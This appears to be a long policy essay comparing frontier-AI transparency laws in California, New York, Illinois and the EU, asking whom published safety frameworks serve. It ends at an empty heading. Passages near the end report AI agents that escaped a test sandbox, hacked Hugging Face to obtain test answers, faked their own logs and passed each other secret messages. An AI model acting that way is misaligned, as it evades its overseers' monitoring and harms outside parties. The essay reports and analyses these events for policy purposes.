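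Five of SB 53's findings come almost word for word from the report's eight key principles, but three of the legislature's small edits kept the publishing or reporting and removed some of the checking. The working group listed "third-party evaluations," whistleblower protections and public-facing information as key instruments of transparency, and the legislature copied the sentence without the evaluations. It kept the claim that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust" but cut the reference to trust-but-verify. It also cut the point that incident reports can help modernize regulators' powers.

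The findings most directly about informing people, which cover awareness, alerts and timely information, do not come from those principles. This slightly supports the informed-public view, since the legislature can't have included them just by copying the list. But the legislature did not follow the working group's advice about standards. One finding calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the act lets each company report on assessments of its own design, in its own format, so both residents and experts would struggle to compare two developers.

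### The summary that California would have written

SB 1047 mainly regulated developers' conduct rather than what they disclosed to the public. The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before training it, unless they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. Each year, a senior officer would certify compliance under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, which would "publicly release summarized findings" based on the certificates.

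A summary by the state would have differed considerably from anything SB 53 produces, because its writer would have had no product to sell and could have described every company in the same terms and identified any outlier. The plan for one is the closest California has come to having someone explain frontier AI risk to its residents. However, the legislature's digest of the bill mentions no standard of clarity, and the division would have worked from certificates of compliance, so the summary might have been dull and uninformative.

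According to a later account by the Assembly committee, the bill that Newsom vetoed would have created a Board of Frontier Models with powers over guidance, audit standards and the scope of the law. It would also have given the public access to redacted versions of developers' records. The account does not mention a summary by the state, so the public would apparently have had to interpret the companies' documents without help.

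SB 1047's stated purposes said less about the public than SB 53's do. The April version had four findings, which covered the benefits of AI, its dangers and the role of state government, but none mentioned informing anybody. The idea does appear in a 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which cited an open letter by current and former OpenAI employees. They complained that companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks with the world. According to the committee, the bill would strengthen those obligations as a means of reducing the risk of catastrophe.

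Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's client note, holds that Wiener then stepped back from direct mandates and relied on transparency and reporting "to achieve similar goals". This account is plausible, and it would explain why the language about information grew as the bill's other powers shrank, because a law that mostly requires disclosure needs a rationale for disclosure.

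The best argument for the informed-public view may be that the legislature needed readers more once it had given up most of its direct controls. Unlike a ban on dangerous releases, a disclosure law protects nobody until someone reads the disclosures and acts on them. Some supporters had trained readers in mind. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener after SB 53 passed, Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security program at Berkeley, predicted that the bill would produce public information that "helps surface signs of threats". Finding those signs in a system card takes training, but voters could still act on what trained readers told them.

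Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 shows some concern for what the public believes. One of his objections was that the bill could give people "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. This objection was about the bill's scope, and he later signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models.

### What SB 53 lost in the summer of 2025

SB 53 got weaker between July and September. The table compares the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on 16 July, including the committee's amendments, with the act that Newsom signed.

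| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of a new model | Company publishes the results | Company publishes summaries of the assessments and results |
| Outside testers | Company publishes their findings, how much access they had, and any limits on what they may disclose | Company publishes the extent of their involvement |
| Release of a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | Company publishes its reasoning | No such duty |
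| Risk from internal use | Company publishes its assessments | Company sends summaries to a state office in confidence |
| Compliance with the company's own safety protocol | Yearly independent audit from 2030 | No audit |
| Incident and whistleblower reports | Attorney general publishes a yearly anonymized summary | State bodies send yearly anonymized reports to the legislature and governor |
| Material change to the framework | Company publishes a justification within 30 days | Same |

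Some of this, such as how long an outside laboratory had access to a model, matters mainly to specialists. An auditor's report can be as technical as any system card, but anyone can understand its conclusion, which is whether the company did what it promised. The committee had delayed the audit requirement until 2030 so that there would be enough auditors. If the legislature had kept it and made companies publish the conclusions, laypeople could have used them without judging the evidence themselves.

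The loss of the internal-use assessments is harder to reconcile with a wish to alert the public. The most serious risks may appear well before a model's release, as the committee told legislators in September. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a test environment, so an assessment of internal use might have given the public relevant information. The committee called it "particularly important" that companies share these assessments, but under the bill it was describing, companies would share them only with the state.

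The committee introduced its list of cuts to the bill with the words "To address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The cuts also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50 in the enacted one, so companies must report on somewhat smaller disasters.

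### New York's borrowed purpose

New York replaced the first text of RAISE instead of trimming it. While the bill was pending, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that New York and Illinois were considering laws that would require companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the entire article, including that ban, with text that does not require audits.

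As in California, the replacement text dropped the controls on conduct and kept the publication requirements. It almost certainly also added the finding borrowed from California. The act's name was already in the June 2025 bill and stayed when the rest of the text was replaced.

The most likely motive for the replacement was uniformity. A company subject to two states' laws would rather comply with one set of documents, and Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that states harmonize their rules to limit the burden on developers. New York's drafting history therefore provides almost no evidence about whether legislators wanted an informed public.

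### "Public understanding" in the European draft

The European drafters wrote public understanding into their text, then took it out. Their second draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with a commitment to publish "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks" where necessary to assess and mitigate those risks. According to the accompanying measure, such information could increase "public awareness and knowledge" of the risks, make society better able to withstand them, and help detect them earlier.

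The final code, published that July, has none of this. Signatories commit to publishing summaries "as necessary", and the code mentions the public only in the heading of Measure 10.2, "Public transparency".

The final code also requires companies to publish less detail than the third draft did. Under the draft, a company that published a document on a model would have had to describe its risk assessment in enough detail to show that the work was rigorous, and summarize its reasons for releasing the model. The final code requires only high-level descriptions of the results and the mitigations. The draft allowed a company to withhold sensitive commercial information only if the harm from disclosing it was disproportionate to the benefit to society. The final code lets companies remove such information without applying that test. It also extends the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models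 to publication, whereas the draft applied it to outside assessments but not to publication.

Still, the March draft was less focused on public understanding than its wording suggests. The duty applied only where publication was necessary for managing risk, so informing the public was already a means to another end. The drafters also considered it "sufficient" to publish frameworks and Model Reports or similar summaries, which are technical documents. In their opening statement, Oliver and colleagues directed readers to a website with two FAQs and an explainer, meant to make the code easier to follow, but they did not ask companies for an explainer. Their list of objectives does mention "a good understanding" of AI models, but among the businesses that build on them.

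Oliver and colleagues explained the first cut in a note. They wrote that publishing redacted frameworks and reports was already common practice in the industry, but that they had narrowed the duty "to better align with the AI Act". This is a fairly good legal reason. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but not to inform the public. A code that exists to help companies comply with the Act cannot easily require something that the Act does not.

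Some respondents thought even the narrowed draft went too far. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the draft still had provisions "beyond AI Act requirements" that would use up companies' limited resources for managing risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group that took part in the drafting, thought it did not go far enough and warned that it was moving away from the spirit of the Act. CAIDP was most concerned that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights had become optional, but it also objected that companies had to disclose only contact details. That rule comes from the code's separate section on technical documentation, but the complaint also fits the safety chapter, where the duty to publish shrank twice in a few months.

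### What the deletions show

Drafters may delete a provision because they no longer want what it would achieve, or because they have to give it up to get the rest of the bill passed. California courts usually treat the removal of a provision from a bill as a reason not to read it back into the law, so a judge is unlikely to order a company to publish its internal-use assessments. But a legislature that gives up one way of informing the public may still have that goal.

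A bargain with opponents better explains the cuts to SB 53. The committee said that it was responding to opponents, and the act still contains the findings about the public. Most of the cuts also affected requirements that were expensive, such as audits, or that could expose secrets. Internal-use assessments may reveal unreleased products and security weaknesses, and the legislature moved them to a confidential channel instead of abolishing them. This suggests that it still valued the information and gave way on who could see it.

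The duty to explain a risky release fits this account less well, since writing down a reason takes very little work. Lawyers may have disliked the duty because a signed explanation of why a company released a model that "would pose a catastrophic risk" would help anyone who later sued. Readers may not have lost much when it was removed, since it applied only if the company itself concluded that the release would pose such a risk, and few companies would ever have written that. The European draft required reasons for release without that condition, so readers lost more when that requirement was deleted. Reasons are often easier for an untrained reader to follow than results, and neither California nor the EU now requires companies to publish their reasons for an ordinary release.

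The bargain explanation can account for what legislators gave up, but not for why they never asked for a page in plain language. Such a page would have taken little effort to write and exposed no secrets, so it should have been easy to keep through any negotiation. Neither the July version of SB 53 nor the European draft that named public understanding as a purpose included one. The provisions that would have helped laypeople most, the state's summary and the audit, came from SB 1047's system of supervision and the working group's wish for verification. If legislators had cared a great deal about whether ordinary people could follow these documents, they would probably have asked for one written for them.

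The European drafters' own explanation suggests that they made at least the first cut because their mandate was limited, not because they had changed their minds. Samwald, Bengio and Schaake chaired working groups for both the March draft and the final code, and they may have valued public understanding as much in July as in March. Their views hardly matter for interpreting the code, however, because its recitals tie every commitment to managing systemic risk.

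## The view that publication is meant for regulators, experts and courts

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Without such a requirement, a company that breaks a safety promise on its website may face criticism, and perhaps a lawsuit for deceiving its customers, but it has usually broken no law about safety. On the accountability view of these laws, the duty to comply is the main reason for publication. The documents are for people who can compare a company's promises with its conduct and act on any difference, such as an attorney general or a specialist in biological weapons. The documents can therefore protect members of the public who never read them.

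The best evidence for this view is the phrase "comply with". A law aimed only at availability would not need the phrase, and one aimed only at informing the public could let companies do as they liked, provided they described it accurately. Anthropic read the bill similarly. In a letter of support, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the company wrote that developers would "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks" or pay penalties. It also argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it already published a framework and would gain if its rivals had to keep to theirs. But the American Enterprise Institute, which sells no models, also credits mandatory transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments.

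### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that an outside laboratory will spend at least three weeks testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons. SB 53 does not require the developer to promise this, but once the promise is in the framework, the developer has a legal duty to keep it.

Now suppose a competitor is about to launch, and the company releases its model after one week of testing. Its transparency report must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the company did to fulfill its framework. Reporting three weeks would be a false statement about its compliance, and so a second violation, while reporting one week would be an admission of the first. The company's safest choice is to write that "independent experts tested the model before release", which is true but hides the problem. A prosecutor could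 call that misleading, because anyone who had read the framework would assume three weeks, but the prosecutor would first need a reason to suspect something.

The company could also change its framework. The 30-day deadline for publishing a material change seems to run from the change itself, so for up to a month the framework on the company's website may differ from the one it is following. A developer accused of a breach could argue that it had dropped the promise before it released the model. It would need convincing internal records to show this, and it would still have to explain the change publicly.

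A California rule on redactions also fits the accountability view. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves evidence for an investigator or a court but does not help ordinary readers, who will never see the missing passages.

Publishing the frameworks, rather than having officials collect them in confidence, adds readers the state doesn't have to pay. The legislature's fiscal estimate was that any new enforcement staff at the state's Department of Justice would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would not pay for many lawyers. Nonprofits, reporters, rival companies and a developer's own employees can also read the frameworks and tell the attorney general what they find.

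This reasoning does not apply to the European code, because the AI Office receives the full framework directly. The public summary must therefore be meant for other readers, such as outside researchers or businesses that build on the model.

### What a breach costs

In California, only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. SB 53 doesn't define a single violation, so it is unclear whether a company that breaks the same promise for four models has committed one violation or four. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These were $10 million and $30 million in the version of RAISE that Hochul signed in December 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's client note *New York’s Frontier AI Law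 Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could sue, but the legislature did not grant this. A lawsuit probably deters the biggest developers more than the fine does, because the attorney general can use it to demand internal test records.

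The penalties apply only to large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller one that misleads people about catastrophic risk.

A late amendment to SB 53 also exempts false or misleading statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A company is probably safe if it honestly reports a test score and later discovers a fault in the test that nobody could have been expected to spot. A company that tells the public its safeguards work when it hasn't checked them may be sincere, but it has not been reasonable. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its framework can't escape a penalty by showing good faith.

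### Whether an accurate but unreadable report can break the law

A report that people can partly understand is a harder case for this view than a wholly unreadable one, which misleads nobody. For example, a risk section might place one plain and true sentence, "the model does not reach our high-risk threshold", above a dense table. A specialist can tell from the table that the test was too small to detect a dangerous model, but other readers will conclude that the model is safe.

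Whether the sentence is misleading depends on whose impression counts, which SB 53 does not specify. Courts ask what a reasonable investor would think in securities cases and what a reasonable consumer would think in advertising cases. If a court applying SB 53 chose a reasonable specialist, the table would correct the false impression and the company would win. If it chose a reasonable California resident, the company would have had to put the warning in words that person could follow. The accountability view and the informed-public view could therefore lead to opposite verdicts.

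Consumer law already protects ordinary people from being misled, even without a law on frontier AI. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on that basis. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges deceptive practices, including that the company concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public. In a deception case, a state generally has to show that the company's conduct was likely to mislead ordinary people. For a broken framework under SB 53, the state only has to show that the company didn't do what it promised.

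An unreadable report could break SB 53 in two other ways. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document", and a report so garbled that even specialists could not work out the test results would hardly be a summary of them. A company could also promise in its framework to publish a plain-language summary with each model, and it would then break the law by leaving the summary out. Otherwise, an accurate report that specialists can follow but laypeople can't is almost certainly lawful.

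### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both sides for Fortune. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to classify such risks. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards for a model with that rating, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

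OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. From its tests and the judgment of its own experts, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked such autonomy. But it also conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

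The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

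This is close to how publication should work on the accountability view. A watchdog compared a framework with what the company had published about a model and made a specific allegation. Part of the dispute is about what a sentence means, which a judge can settle without knowing much about AI. The rest is about whether the model could work alone for long periods, which depends on test results that outsiders could check only indirectly, from the performance of an older model.

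The good-faith exemption would probably not settle such a case, because the main charge is failure to comply. The court would have to decide what the framework required. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they also tend to read penalty laws narrowly, and SB 53 gives no guidance on how to read a framework. The court might also have to decide whether OpenAI's safety report clarified the framework or changed it. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification.

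Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own safety plan, may change it as needed, and only has to follow it and be honest about it. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. If one developer promises three weeks of outside testing and another promises "outside testing where appropriate", only the first is at much risk of breaking its promise.

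However, a company that has already published a firm promise must justify withdrawing it, and customers or employees may object. These pressures don't apply to a company writing its first framework, because it has no earlier promise to withdraw. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may help, though a company could meet it by describing a weak practice thoroughly.

Attorneys general have also had to rely on information from other sources. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion at Hugging Face. Their account of it cites press reports and Hugging Face's interim technical report. California's November lawsuit over the same incident does use OpenAI's public assurances. Published documents are good evidence of what a company claimed, but they are much less likely to reveal what it did, particularly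 if the company didn't know.

### Employees who can see what outsiders cannot

An employee is usually the person best placed to know that a promised test never took place. SB 53 therefore bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act, but the act does not list newspapers.

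These protections are fairly strong for the employees they cover. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report quarterly to directors and officers.

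But the whistleblower protections cover few people. They apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer in the billing department who finds a falsified test result doesn't qualify, and neither does a contractor who ran the test, because the legislature removed contractors from the bill at a late stage. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

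Calling whistleblower protection an "illusion" is a little too strong, because California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report violations of law, and SB 53 leaves it intact for those who are not covered employees. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promises three weeks of outside testing and a billing engineer who is not covered learns that the laboratory allowed only one, the engineer can report a violation of SB 53. If the framework promised nothing about outside testing, a rushed test might break no law. SB 53's own whistleblower rules would then protect only a covered employee, and only if the danger was specific and substantial. A vague framework therefore gives the attorney general less to enforce and most employees less that they can safely report.

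Cooley notes that New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, and that the March 2026 amendment removed the whole section. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state attorney general's office has since publicized a portal for tech workers with information about dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The portal makes reporting easier, but it does not stop employers from firing workers who report.

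### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

Section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act lets New York's new office, known as DIGIT, consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could use this power to give specialists the details they need to judge a result, for instance by making companies publish how long each test lasted and whether the model's safeguards were switched off. The power is some evidence for the accountability view, because using it depends on somebody reading the first documents closely enough to notice what is missing.

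DIGIT is still small. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, a deputy director who used to run compliance at an AI security company. The office will write annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act. The attorney general's new enforcement unit was still hiring in November, EconoTimes reported, and will develop policy proposals as well as bring cases. Congress may limit what either office can do, since the White House has urged it to override state AI laws.

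In the Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They conclude that the state will need better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI takes over AI research. These would mostly help people who check companies. One of the study's contributors now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, so the study's reading of SB 53 may have some influence in practice.

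The study also has an unusual layout for a policy report. The first part is for readers who want a general understanding, and each later chapter opens with an introduction that gives the core argument, so readers who don't need the difficult details can skip them. SB 53 permits developers to arrange system cards the same way, so that one document could serve both specialists and laypeople, but does not require it.

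Illinois has gone further than California and New York. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit each large developer's compliance every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a first, with no counterpart in the other two states. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, a statement on the bill before it became law, says developers would have to publish redacted audit reports.

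| | SB 53, California Legislature | RAISE, Cooley | SB 315, Latham & Watkins and Illinois Senate Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None; dropped from the bill | None; dropped by the amendment | Every year from 2028, with a redacted public report |
| Own whistleblower rules | For employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None; dropped by the amendment | For employees who raise safety concerns |

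Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as one from transparency to verification. An auditor could check things an outside reader can't, such as whether the laboratory really had its three weeks. On the accountability view, the laws should include audits, so the lack of audits in the other two laws counts somewhat against the view. If the California legislature had cared most about checking companies, it would probably have fought harder to keep the audits it dropped.

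Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that Illinois's audit requirement describes a profession that does not exist. The delay until 2028 allows some time to create one. California may help, because it recently passed laws to set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems. According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California is also one of many governments interested in making audits compulsory, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

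The deeper problem is that when auditors check a company against its own framework, a developer that promised little can pass easily. Recommendations that California released on 18 November 2026 would address this. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing should be mandatory at every stage from training to deployment. In the same press release, Newsom accuses Donald Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and so "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". That criticism partly applies to SB 53, which also lets companies write their own rules, although it holds them to what they write.

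### Whether experts will tell anyone else

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) think companies should ask who will read a disclosure, and what those readers will decide with it, before they publish. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has issued its own disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope.) The question applies to any disclosure rule, and for SB 53 it divides the accountability view in two, because the intended readers need different information. An attorney general deciding whether to sue needs a clear promise and evidence that the company broke it, while a virologist deciding whether to believe a test result needs to know how the company ran the test.

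The cuts of summer 2025 removed much of what a virologist would have wanted from SB 53, so the act does much more for the attorney general. Three industry groups thanked the legislature for lowering the level of detail. The act still requires developers to keep their promises and bans them from misleading people. There is therefore a quite strong case that it is meant for regulators and courts, but only a rather weak one that it is meant for scientific experts.

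The main objection to the accountability view is that experts can check only what companies publish and have no duty to explain it to anyone. A specialist who finds something alarming deep in a long document may write a technical paper about it, or do nothing. The people who bear the risk would then be no better informed than before, and they would be relying on experts they did not choose and cannot question.

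Supporters of this view reply that most people learn about complicated risks from others. Hardly anyone reads the trial data for a medicine before taking it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how this can work for AI. The Midas Project read the technical documents, and Fortune then explained what a "high" rating meant, what OpenAI had promised and why the two sides disagreed, so general readers could follow the argument without opening the Preparedness Framework.

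Writing for specialists does not have to exclude other readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe Anthropic's threat intelligence reports, which the company writes mainly for governments, cybersecurity teams and other developers. One case in the September 2026 report concerns a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, and readers need no training to see why that is worrying. However, concrete cases of misuse are easier to explain than the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

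The comparison with medicine is also imperfect because doctors and pharmacists have a professional duty to explain risks to their patients, whereas watchdogs and reporters choose what to pass on. They have good reason to choose accusations, since a developer breaking its framework is newsworthy. If a developer followed its framework and found that its new model gives more help with weapons than the last one, a watchdog looking for violations would have nothing to report. New York's annual reports could fill some of that gap if DIGIT covers rising risks as well as violations, in terms that people outside the field can follow.

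## What governments are told and the public is not

Watchdogs and reporters can only explain what they can get hold of, and California and New York send some of the most useful information to a state office in confidence. When a large developer releases a model, it publishes a summary of the catastrophic risks. When it uses a model only inside the company, to write code or run experiments, it sends that summary to the state instead. (In California, this was one of the concessions to the bill's opponents.)

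AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they offer to customers, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). The public can therefore read only about the weaker models.

### What the states receive

Under California's SB 53, large developers send their internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The Legislature told the office to restrict these summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The office and the attorney general may share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. An attorney general who wants to check whether a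 company follows its framework may have to ask the company for a document that the state already holds. This fits poorly with the view that SB 53 exists to equip enforcers.

SB 53 also requires companies to summarize only "any assessment" of internal use, so a company that assesses little has little to send. Its framework must still describe how it approaches the subject. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a reporting duty rewards companies for skipping assessments unless the law sets a minimum.

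The second confidential channel is for critical safety incidents, which a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the people in danger, though the authority presumably would.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption for incident reports fits the legislature's finding that reporting incidents "to the government" lets it monitor, assess and respond to threats. The legislature states its wish to alert the public in a separate finding. The view that the law aims at public understanding can therefore explain why companies publish frameworks, but it does not easily explain why incident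 reports are exempt, since incidents are the most obvious thing to alert people about. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reprints the finding that the public needs "timely and accurate information" just above its description of a portal for confidential reports.

### Redactions and omissions

Companies may also redact the documents they do publish. Under SB 53, a redaction must be necessary to protect the company's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company decides what is necessary, without needing an official's approval. But it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

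If a company writes that it removed the names of two pathogens from a test because they could help someone make a weapon, readers know what is missing and can judge whether the rest of the test still makes sense. If it writes only "redacted for security reasons", they learn almost nothing about what was removed. That wording probably falls short of the law in most cases, because it gives a justification but doesn't describe the character of the missing material. Even with a good description, only someone who can obtain the original, such as the attorney general, can check whether the redaction was necessary.

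A bigger weakness is that a company rarely needs to redact a summary, because leaving out a detail doesn't count as a redaction. If a model gave dangerous answers to 3 of 40 questions about a virus, a company that published all 40 results with those three blacked out would have to explain the redactions. It could instead write "the model gave limited assistance" without explaining what it left out. When California's legislators replaced published results with summaries in 2025, they therefore weakened the redaction rule too, perhaps without noticing. The rule matters more for frameworks, which must cover ten listed subjects.

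### The yearly report

The public counterpart to the confidential incident reports is a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information". California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first by 1 January 2027 and send it to the legislature and the governor. New York's first is due in 2028. SB 53 doesn't require California's office to publish its report. The public will probably be able to read it anyway, because the official list of agency reports, in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to it.

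The report may not contain much. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so a detailed description of an incident would be easy to trace to one of them, and the office can preserve anonymity only by being vague. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Very few events count as critical safety incidents, and the report covers nothing else, so the public will not learn even in aggregate what companies found when they assessed their internal models.

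### Whether the OpenAI break-in counted

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test case for the definition so far. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop them. The models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, compared them with what was known in July. They note that New York and Illinois define the term identically.

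| Kind of incident | The OpenAI case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No, because the damage was far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
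| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

As the third row shows, the law covers AI agents loose in another company's servers only if somebody is injured or the damage is enormous, which may surprise people who expect a law on catastrophic risk to cover all such cases. By the time there is that much harm, the government would probably know without a report that something had gone wrong.

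Only the fourth kind might apply, and only if every part of it is true. Arnold and Llerena thought the first part, deception, was uncertain because public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left each other secret messages, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like deception aimed at monitoring.

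SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only behavior that an evaluation was "designed to elicit". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment and not, as far as anyone knows, to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

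That leaves "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to satisfy. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. But it can reasonably be argued that this part was satisfied, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both without instructions. A cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion is also realistic, since the NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion in damage by common estimates. A court would still have to decide what the risk had increased from, because SB 53 gives no baseline.

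The state decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That was a defensible reading of the evidence available before METR published its findings on 26 August. Arnold and Llerena had already criticized the circularity of this threshold in July. Often nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk without the information a report is supposed to provide.

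If the office keeps to its decision, its first yearly report could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but in this incident a developer lost control of its own models, which is one of the dangers the law names.

Confidentiality also makes it hard for legislators to tell how well the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

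### How the public found out

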